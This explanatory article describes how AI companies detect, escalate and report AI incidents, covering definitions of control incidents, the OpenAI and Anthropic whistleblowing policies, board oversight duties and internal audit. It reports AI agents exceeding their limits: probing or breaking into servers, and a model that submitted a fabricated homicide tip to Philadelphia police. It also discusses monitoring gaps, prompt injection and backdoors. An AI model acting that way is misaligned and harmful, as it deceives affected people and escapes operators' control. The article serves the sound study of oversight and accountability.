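# Corporate AI incident reporting and whistleblowing: how internal findings reach boards and regulators

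## What counts as an AI incident and whom it can be reported to

In corporate AI incident reporting, a company that builds or runs AI systems reports what it learns about their failures to its managers and directors, and sometimes to regulators, the people affected and the public. In whistleblowing, an employee reports this information outside the usual channels, often without the company's permission. Aviation, nuclear power and computer security have had such arrangements for decades. AI developers are still building theirs, and the work became more urgent in 2026, when AI agents (programs that take many steps towards a goal without a human approving each one) began reaching real websites and servers that nobody had meant them to reach.

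### Findings, incidents and near misses

A finding is anything a company learns about a risk or failure in its AI systems, whether from monitoring, a test, an audit or an employee's report. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, breaks a rule set for it or defeats a safeguard, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. For example, if an engineer notices that a test environment has a live internet connection it should not have, that is a finding. If an agent has already probed the connection but gone no further, the company has had a near miss. If the agent has used the connection to get into someone else's server, the company has had an incident.

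In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published narrower definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. This voluntary guide sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for what most people would call "advanced AI".

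Their central term is the control incident, an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans able to oversee it. The limits may be explicit or implicit. The event may happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. When an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them (prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent as having followed instructions, and they do not count its action as the primary cause of a control incident. They apply the same reasoning to a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*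 that a jailbreak and an agent crossing a boundary by itself can make similar headlines but are very different events, because only the jailbreak involves a person trying to make the system misbehave.

A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident, an older category for which most companies already have procedures. NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that affect information or an information system, such as someone without lawful authority endangering its confidentiality or availability. Under that definition the system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being asked to. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, writes to strangers or moves machinery it was not meant to touch has caused a control incident and possibly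 no cybersecurity incident. Conversely, a thief who copies a model's files has caused a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the AI did nothing.

Security teams have long looked for intruders, but an agent in a control incident usually already has access through credentials the company gave it. A monitor built to spot break-ins may therefore miss it. Many control incidents will also fall outside notification duties that apply only when data is stolen or damaged.

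In everyday use, "AI incident" has a wider meaning than any of this. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) lists attacks on AI systems alongside harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), presented at the same workshop, sorts events by the AI's role. The AI can be the victim, or it can be a deceiver used by an attacker to write better fraudulent emails or by a defender as a decoy.

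The agencies define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Safety engineers value near misses because they are more common than accidents and do less harm. According to Hoefer, near misses can also show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows what failed once. However, the definition relies heavily on the company's judgment of what might have happened. If a manager decides that the risk was not foreseeable, the event will not be recorded as a near miss.

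### Sharing, reporting and responding

People tend to use the same name for several things a company can do once it has a finding. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which distinguishes three activities.

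Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It needs no triggering event, runs in many directions and depends on trust. In March 2025, the forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers weaknesses in models, threats against them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes.

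In incident reporting, a company formally notifies a government body that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. Information goes only from the company to the government body. A law or an order usually requires the report, though a company may also report voluntarily.

Incident response means containing the event, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The developer's technical, legal and security teams lead the response, and they may bring in outside lawyers, forensic consultants or, in serious cases, government agencies.

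The forum keeps these apart because rules made for one can damage another. If telling peers about a weakness obliges a company to report it to a regulator, companies will share fewer weaknesses. If companies must report the root cause before their engineers have worked it out, regulators will get early reports that are wrong. An agency may also be able to receive reports without having staff who can act on them.

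This sorting becomes contentious for near misses. The forum would leave most of them out of formal reporting and have companies share them voluntarily, arguing that broad triggers could bury the serious cases and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. Hoefer cites work by GovAI, an AI governance think tank, that instead recommends extending reporting regimes to cover near misses. The forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, and its brief gives no figures from aviation, nuclear power or any other field to show that broad definitions overwhelm the recipients. Its worry is still reasonable, because a large developer's monitors may flag more events in a week than a small agency could read in a year. Any rule that includes near misses therefore needs a way to pick out the important ones.

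### From the first alarm to the outside world

Escalation means passing a finding to someone with more authority to act on it. Titles and committees vary by company, but the usual steps are much the same everywhere, and somebody can let the matter drop at any of them.

Reporting starts with whoever or whatever first notices a problem, such as an engineer reading a strange log, an automated monitor, an outside tester or the owner of a server that an agent has disturbed. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to open a channel for reports from affected outsiders and to test their monitors. A finding can be lost at this stage because nobody looked in the right place. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes how an earlier search missed a batch of transcripts. Staff came upon the batch only in August, and when they scanned it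 they found an intrusion from January 2026.

An engineer on call, or a small security or safety team, then triages the alarm, deciding whether it is real and how serious the event is. The severity rating probably matters more than any later decision, since it determines who hears of the event and how quickly. The federal guide recommends that companies set their criteria and scores in advance, but it lists severity scores among the areas for future work, so a "high" at one company may currently be a "medium" at another. If an engineer files the event as an ordinary software bug, perhaps in good faith, it goes no further.

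A finding with a high rating goes to a responsible officer, who might be a head of safety, a chief security officer or a senior lawyer. This person decides whether the event meets the company's definition of an incident or a legal one, orders staff to preserve the evidence, and can restrict the system or shut it down. The company also starts getting legal advice at about this point, which gives it a motive to write less down. A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that this record is useful to anyone trying to prevent a repeat, but could be just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

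Senior managers take over when the remedy is expensive, such as delaying a release or telling a large customer. They also largely control what the board hears. Directors meet a few times a year and work from papers that management prepares, so a chief executive can keep a finding from them by leaving it off the agenda or reducing it to one reassuring line in a summary. Some companies give directors a second source, an internal audit unit that checks whether controls work and reports to the board as well as to the managers it checks. A board committee, often the one for audit or risk, can respond to a finding by ordering an investigation, demanding changes or insisting that the company tell outsiders, or it can decide that management is handling the matter adequately.

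News of an incident may go outside the company to regulators, affected parties and the public, in no fixed order. The law requires some of these reports. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" to authorities. Affected parties need to know so they can check their own systems and records. The public often gets the least detail. The federal guide has one practice for each audience, including one on notifying government.

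It is not always clear who should report an incident. If a hospital uses an agent that a software firm built on a third company's model, and the agent misbehaves, each of the three may assume another will report it. NIST's bulletin on its workshop lists dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to be done.

An employee can leave this path at any point. Some take the finding over a manager's head to the safety officer, internal audit or a director. Others go to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. The law forbids employers to punish someone for making a protected disclosure, and whether a report qualifies as one can depend on its subject and who receives it. Employees have an obvious reason to leave the path when their own boss is blocking a finding, but a single employee often knows only some of the facts and cannot order anyone to preserve the logs.

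### Two lags: the Philadelphia police tip

Each step takes time, and a 2026 case shows why it matters which step caused the delay. On 18 July, an automated test at Anthropic had a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects information about unsolved killings, and the model filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area at the time. The website contained no description of a perpetrator.

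The tip seems to have been a control incident, although this is not obvious. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the company notes that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", and the model's assignment was to perform tasks on web pages. The tip counts as a control incident only if it broke an implicit limit (do not lie to the police about a homicide) and was significant even though no detective read it. Both conditions seem to be met. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted as a category of misbehaviour, and says that the real-world impact of all the cases the company had identified was minimal. The police found no sign of a breach or of compromised data, so they had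 no cybersecurity incident to report.

According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. It alerted the police on 7 October, met them the next day and published its report on 9 October.

The detection lag is the time between an incident and the company's discovery of it, which here was 72 days. The disclosure lag is the time between that discovery and when the company tells a given outside party. It was nine days for the police and eleven for the public. The amount of detail may also differ by audience. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, and the police department identified itself.

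The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. This phrase combines two delays. Anthropic did not know there was anything to report until 72 days after the tip, and the warning came nine days later, on day 81. The Straits Times reported that the authorities criticised the company for "taking two months to report the incident", but by the newspaper's own dates, reporting took nine days.

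The two delays need different remedies. A rule that companies must warn affected parties within three days of discovery would have moved the call to the police from 7 October to 1 October, but it would not have shortened the 72 days before discovery. To shorten those, Anthropic needed to monitor what its test agents were sending to live websites, and its fixes were of that kind. It shut down the testing process responsible, added a validation step for future tests, and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

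The nine-day wait is harder to judge. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department's site had marked the tip as spam and nobody had forwarded it, so the wait did no visible damage. But the police did not know of the tip until Anthropic told them, and before it called, Anthropic had no obvious way of knowing whether a detective was looking for the witness. As far as the company knew on 28 September, the tip could have been misleading a murder inquiry.

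### Four views on which route to rely on

People who study these failures disagree about which reporting route to rely on most. Some would let companies handle incidents first and disclose them voluntarily, because their engineers understand the systems best and will speak more freely if candour isn't penalised. Others would rely on boards and auditors, who can overrule management from within. Directors of Delaware corporations also have a legal duty to set up a reporting system for serious risks and respond to its warnings. Advocates of mandatory reporting to government argue that companies can't be relied on to disclose embarrassing incidents, and that only an authority receiving reports from every developer can see patterns across them. Still others would rely on employees, and on laws that protect them when they report outside the company, because every other route passes through someone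 with a reason to block the finding.

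## The case for letting companies handle incidents first

An AI company's own staff are nearly always the first to handle a finding, whatever the law requires later. Much of the argument for leaving them in charge at that stage is sound. It is mostly about knowledge and timing, and it doesn't require companies to be unusually honest.

### Why the company might go first

When an agent does something it shouldn't, investigators need the transcript of what the model wrote, the commands it ran, the test settings and the model's training history. At the start, only the company has this evidence, and an outsider who obtained it would still need the company's engineers to explain it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore puts much of its emphasis on companies having response plans, tested escalation procedures and contacts at the relevant outside bodies before anything goes wrong, because a company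 that builds these under pressure will do it badly.

Expertise matters even more when the finding depends on judgment. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) advises staff to raise most safety worries in ordinary research and launch discussions, because resolving them "can be a high context endeavor". For example, an engineer's complaint that a test missed something is hard to assess without knowing which other tests checked for the same thing.

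Early accounts of an incident can also be wrong. In the first hours, engineers may not know whether an agent acted on its own or followed an attacker's hidden commands, and the two cases need different fixes and warnings. A company that has to guess may cause a customer to search for an intruder who doesn't exist. This is the practical problem behind the forum's complaint about reporting deadlines set as if engineers had already found the root cause.

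Publicity can also do harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives several reasons for redacting parts of the company's published risk reports, including legal duties, trade secrets, personal privacy and the danger that someone could exploit the information. The last is probably the strongest. Until engineers fix a broken safeguard, people can use an exact description of how it failed to break it again, and the same method may work on a competitor's model.

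Protecting trade secrets is a more self-interested reason, but one that companies take seriously. OpenAI (2026) said when it released its revised policy that it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing company secrets. It forbids current and former employees to reveal secrets unless they have a legal right to make a protected disclosure, citing the technology's importance to US national security. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a generally pro-whistleblower article, grants that executives "rightly fear" making their companies unmanageable or giving staff a licence to leak.

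Finally, people may speak more freely in private. The forum argues that companies soon stop sharing useful safety information if they expect it to lead to penalties or lawsuits, or to help a rival. Individual engineers probably react the same way and may write vaguer notes on a failure if they expect outsiders to read them.

Some critics of the companies accept part of this case. Karl Koch, who co-leads the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, told Transformer that good internal channels reduce misconduct and catch risks early. Whistleblowers also tend to try internal channels first. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites a figure from the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that in 75% of successful whistleblower cases in 2021, the person had first reported internally.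 But the figure also gives a reason to doubt those channels, since all of those people ended up going to the SEC anyway.

These arguments strongly support letting a company investigate first, but they do much less to support letting it decide who else hears about the incident. A company can keep its logs private and still warn the owner of a server that its agent has disturbed. It can also mark an early report as provisional and give a regulator details in confidence that it would not publish. There is also little evidence for the benefits of private handling. The forum says that the first year of its members' information-sharing agreement led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it doesn't describe any of them. The case therefore depends heavily on what happens to an unwelcome finding inside the company, and two developers have published enough of their rules for outsiders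 to see where such a finding is supposed to go.

### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI first published its internal reporting policy in October 2024. A few months earlier, insiders had complained that its non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, which OpenAI denied. The first policy was three pages long, and the current one, dated 12 January 2026, is thirteen. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, and sorts their reports into two kinds.

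Misconduct means breaking the law, a regulation or an OpenAI policy, or endangering health and safety at work. Examples range from fraud and harassment to intentional violations of company policies on developing, testing or using AI safely. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if no one has done anything wrong. OpenAI's examples include unsafe model outputs, weak safeguards, gaps in testing or launch procedures, and failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling severe risks.

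OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal department, the Compliance team, security investigators or the Integrity Line, a reporting service the company opened in April 2024. The company prefers that staff raise safety concerns through normal discussion, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. The line accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify the sender, and Compliance, which runs the line, can ask follow-up questions through it without learning who is answering.

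OpenAI handles the two kinds of report very differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the case to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and determines whether anyone broke a law or policy, then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days. If the allegations are serious enough, the company may tell the board's Audit Committee.

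Safety concerns have none of those deadlines, and OpenAI states that the process "is not considered a formal investigation". Compliance and subject-matter experts review whether the right decision-makers are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They may conclude that the concern is a business or policy decision already in the proper hands, or they may escalate it to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the reporter when the review is over.

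According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the separate category for safety is one of the revision's main improvements. The category probably makes it easier to raise a concern when nobody has broken a rule. But an employee who uses it gets a weaker procedure than one who reports a false expense claim.

OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, as any adverse action against people for using the policy or to discourage them from raising concerns. This covers dismissal, demotion, loss of responsibilities, harassment and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. It does not cover "honest feedback or performance management". Some such exception is necessary, or filing a report would shield a person from any criticism. But a vindictive manager could easily pass off retaliation as honest feedback, and the company is the first to judge whether a bad review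 was honest. People who report a concern that turns out to be wrong are still protected if their belief was reasonable.

OpenAI's policy lets staff go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. It lists Congress, the SEC and the California Attorney General's hotline, among others, and mentions reports of "potentially catastrophic safety issues". Journalists and independent safety groups are not on the list, and the company counts media leaks as misconduct. An appendix for staff in the European Union says that, in limited circumstances, EU law may protect someone who goes public, such as when an internal report led to no appropriate action.

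### Anthropic's officer and its board

Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower document. AIWI noted at the time that it covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and left other misconduct to unpublished policies. Anthropic released a revised version internally in February 2026 and posted it on 24 March (Anthropic, 2026). The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Version 3.4 of the scaling policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets out what the reporting process must include.

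Staff can report under their own names, or anonymously through an outside tool called NAVEX. Reports go mainly to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the scaling policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that only Anthropic, out of twelve developers, documented a post like this in detail.

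The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, makes judgment calls on what the policy means, and receives reports that the company has broken it. An employee who objects to a release may therefore be complaining to one of the people who approved it. Anthropic addresses this by letting employees choose who receives their report. At least one other recipient must be an executive who does not report to the officer, and if the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. In the December 2025 version, complaints about the officer's conduct went to the company's President.

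Anthropic must also update its board every quarter on internal reports of possible breaches, whether or not it has substantiated them. It must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and it may also tell the public. OpenAI makes no such promise in its policy, which leaves staff to judge whether a board committee should hear about a particular case.

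Anthropic promises to protect people who report concerns from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. They can therefore criticise the company, but not necessarily publish its documents. The scaling policy does not list the regulators that staff may approach. However, Anthropic said in answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that its whistleblowing policy, which was not public, fully protects people who go to outside parties when internal channels fail or have a conflict of interest.

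### What the other developers have published

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published much less. In the same survey, Google DeepMind said its policy was public and cited Google's code of conduct, which describes ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) still counts the company as having no public whistleblowing policy, because the detailed rules are in internal documents.

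Meta's code of conduct also describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation. It refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the institute could not find a published copy. xAI had published only a brief statement that employees are protected when they report "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies. It privately told the institute that its policy covered violations of laws and regulations, but it did not tick the boxes for breaches of its own safety framework or for safety concerns about conduct that breaks no rule. The institute found nothing for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai.

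All of this was true in November 2025, and when AIWI looked again in January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies. Any of these companies may have a decent reporting channel that outsiders can't see, and California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to run one. But OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies whose published rules let an outsider see how a complaint would be handled.

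### A shortened test under both policies

Suppose an evaluator is running a ten-day test of whether a new model will sabotage the work it is given. On the sixth day, a manager stops the test because the results so far are clean and the release date is close. The evaluator had left the longest tasks until last and thinks they were the most likely to reveal a problem. No one has been harmed or has obviously broken a rule.

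If this happened at OpenAI, managers, Compliance staff or lawyers could settle the matter at five points:

1. The evaluator's manager may hear of it first, since OpenAI encourages staff to start with normal discussion. It expects managers to escalate promptly, but this manager is the one who stopped the test. The evaluator can skip this step and go straight to Compliance.
2. Compliance presumably decides which kind of report it has received. If somebody intentionally broke a testing policy, this is misconduct. If not, it is a gap in a launch process, which OpenAI lists as a safety concern.
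3. On the misconduct track, the investigators, who may include company lawyers, decide whether anyone broke a policy. They then agree the outcome with a manager.
4. On the safety track, Compliance and its experts ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If the executives who approved the release knew that the test had ended on day six, the review can stop there.
5. Compliance also decides whether to take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

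The evaluator's complaint is most likely to end at the fourth point. The evaluator thinks the test was too short, but the reviewers want to know whether the executives were properly informed when they accepted it. Both sides could be right. AIWI found no way in the policy for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome to appeal or to go directly to the board's safety committee. The evaluator would still be free to go to an outside authority at any stage.

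At Anthropic, the evaluator could choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and another executive, and the company's own people would then have four decisions to make:

1. They decide whether the complaint describes a possible breach at all. Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating risks but sets no minimum length for a test, and the officer has the job of interpreting such phrases. The evaluator's case is stronger if one of the company's earlier risk reports described a ten-day test, because Anthropic undertakes to keep to the safety measures it describes there or report noteworthy departures.
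2. If the officer approved the release, somebody must decide whether the complaint is about the officer's conduct, and so must go to a director. The policy does not say whether approving a release after a shortened test would count.
3. They investigate, and decide whether they have substantiated the complaint.
4. If they have, they decide whether it involves a material safety risk. If it does, they must tell the board promptly. If it doesn't, the board will hear of it in the next quarterly update.

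On paper, once managers at Anthropic have accepted the complaint as a report of a possible breach, they can't keep it from the board altogether, because the quarterly updates include even reports that the company has rejected. But they can still reduce it to a line in a summary, and a quarterly update may come too late for a release that is days away. Neither OpenAI's reporting policy nor Anthropic's scaling policy requires the company to delay the release while it considers the complaint.

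### The investigator's employer

Nearly everyone who makes these decisions works for the company that the complaint is about. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, a US non-profit, that company lawyers who receive complaints must "act in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". AIWI also notes that OpenAI does not rule out claiming legal privilege over its internal discussions of a report, which could keep those discussions out of evidence if the reporter later sued for retaliation. Even a scrupulous investigator who isn't a lawyer has a manager at the company, and may own shares that will be worth more if the release goes ahead.

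OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which the researchers deny. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) then concluded more broadly that when self-policing is voluntary, a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest".

The companies reply, in part, that they have given their investigators some independence. The Future of Life Institute asked them to choose among three descriptions of their whistleblowing function. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the strongest, in which the function can open investigations on its own, including into senior managers, and hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI's conflict-of-interest check and Anthropic's alternative recipients for reports are also meant to provide independence.

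They also argue that losing an argument is different from being silenced. OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it in good faith, with sound reasoning and after real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is a fair point, because a company can't reopen every release when one evaluator wanted four more days, and an outside investigator might well side with the manager.

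The reply about independence is weaker than it looks, at least for OpenAI. The survey answers are self-reported. The power to open an investigation also helps only people whose complaints lead to one, and under OpenAI's current policy a safety concern leads to a review instead. The independence OpenAI described in 2025 may therefore do more for someone reporting fraud than for someone reporting a shortened safety test.

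An older case at Anthropic shows both the appeal and the difficulty of self-review. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several failures to meet the letter of its scaling policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal in every case, then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that this would avoid rushed, poorer tests. Many companies would have kept quiet about a three-day delay, and the longer interval may have been the right decision, but the same company found the breaches, judged the risk minimal and relaxed the rule.

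Anthropic now plans to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it has followed the scaling policy's main procedures. It will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In the imagined case, the reviewer could confirm that somebody had logged the evaluator's report, investigated it and told the board, but the review would not cover whether the last four days of the test would have found anything.

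## The case for relying on boards and auditors

Most directors aren't responsible for launching products, and they can overrule the managers who are. People who favor relying on boards therefore want to add two things to a company's internal channels: a way for bad news to reach directors without a manager deciding whether to pass it on, and a check by someone who doesn't answer to management that what directors hear is true. The evidence would mostly stay inside the company, which keeps much of the appeal of letting companies act on findings first.

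### What Delaware law asks of directors

Directors have a legal reason to want this information. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share sale. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent are also Delaware corporations, so the directors of all five companies owe a duty of oversight under Delaware law.

Lawyers name the duty after Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million to resolve claims that it had paid doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to notice. In 1996, Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting such problems to them. In Stone v. Ritter (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach the duty if they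 utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring its warnings.

Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) is an example of the first kind of failure. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream. In 2015, its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and it had to recall everything it sold. Managers had received reports of listeria in the plants well before the outbreak, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to bring it test results. Blue Bell argued that it followed federal food rules and that managers regularly briefed directors on operations. The court held that this was not enough for a risk so central to the business, and let the suit proceed.

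In 2021, a Delaware judge let a similar suit proceed against Boeing's directors, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, managers sent directors safety information when they saw fit, and employees' safety complaints had no route to the board. The judge also found a plausible case that the directors had ignored the warning of the first crash, in October 2018, by treating it largely as a public relations problem and accepting management's assurances about the aircraft. The second crash came less than five months later. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

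In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that senior officers also owe this duty and must report warning signs upwards. A head of safety who withholds a finding could therefore be at risk of personal liability.

Most of these suits still fail. Shareholders must show bad faith, which usually means that directors knew they were not doing their job, so carelessness isn't enough. Shareholders must also plead detailed facts before they can demand documents or testimony in the lawsuit. They get many of those facts by using their right to inspect company records, which Delaware narrowed in 2025 largely to formal board materials. A board that has a safety committee, sees some slides and keeps minutes of a discussion will therefore usually win, even if the slides were misleading.

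The first part of the test is fairly easy to apply to an AI developer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its directors could hardly argue later that model misbehaviour was a side issue. To be safe, they would want a committee responsible for it, a regular place on the agenda, and a rule about which incidents managers must bring them. The second part gives a reported control incident some legal weight, since directors who have read that an agent broke out of its test environment take a legal risk if they do nothing.

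The duty covers AI less well in other ways. Delaware judges apply it most readily when a company has broken the law, and are reluctant to punish directors for business risks that turned out badly. A company whose model deceives its testers may not have broken any law. Statutes such as SB 53 and the EU AI Act help, because a board that ignores an incident may also be ignoring a legal obligation. Company law also varies by state, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

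Outsiders can't enforce the duty of oversight either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh investors' returns alongside a public mission and the interests of people the company materially affects, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). But Delaware gives those people no right to sue the directors. If an AI agent damages a stranger's server, the duty helps the stranger only to the extent that shareholders are harmed too.

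### What the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic hear

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. Altman left it that September, and it became an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee would also receive regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release, though the announcement gave no schedule for them. It could delay a launch until its safety concerns were addressed.

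The committee's power became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation. Under terms that the Delaware attorney general published, the committee belongs to the foundation's board. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the release meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair may attend the company's board meetings as an observer but may not be a member of that board.

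That is a strong formal power, but in the imagined case of the shortened test, the committee could use it only if an executive or the Compliance team told it what had happened.

Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on possible breaches of the scaling policy, and SB 53 requires quarterly reports to directors on what employees have raised. The company's published rules are less explicit about the board's power to stop a release. Under the 2025 versions of the scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model that had reached a new level of risk. Before going ahead, they shared their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors could object, and a board can always overrule its chief executive, but the policy did not require their approval.

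According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees have no financial interest in the company, and a special class of stock lets them elect and remove some of its directors. This is the Trust's main power, and the trustees have used it to appoint, for example, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as Anthropic announced. In October 2026 the Trust added the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs as a trustee. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the coming share sale to put more pressure on the whole structure.

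Shortly before the sale, the Trust's board majority was weaker than it sounded. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous review of the company's charter, found that the Trust could fill four of the seven board seats. One of the four was empty on 7 October, so the Trust's appointees held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. The agreement that governs the Trust isn't public.

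Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The filing lists five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders keep 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, while the Trust appoints a majority of directors (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The blogger Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which looks to him like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

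This arrangement should protect directors from ordinary investors who want faster releases, but it protects them less from the founders, who also run the company. Replacing a director also takes too long to affect a release due next week.

### An auditor who reports to the board

If directors learn about the company mostly from executives, one remedy is to give the board its own staff. Banks and listed companies have long had internal auditors, who usually report to the board through its audit committee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that AI developers should have them too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) describes how this could work. A chief audit executive would propose a plan of audits based on the company's largest risks, the board would approve it, and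 the auditors would report their results to the board.

Auditors could work at three levels. At the model level, they would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do, and whether filters block harmful outputs when someone tries hard to get past them. This is the most direct check on the danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay releases, and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards.

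Auditing the surrounding systems means checking access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response under real conditions. An auditor might pick twenty alarms from the past month and trace who heard about each one. Much of the method already exists in computer security, so the cost is moderate. Such an audit can show whether staff would notice that someone had bypassed a safeguard, but not how often people succeed in bypassing it.

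Governance audits check whether the right people make decisions with the right information, including whether findings move up the company as its rules require. They are the cheapest kind of audit because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, and their results stay valid the longest. But they can miss serious problems when the paperwork is in order. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on file in 2017 but left a known software flaw unpatched, and hackers exploited it.

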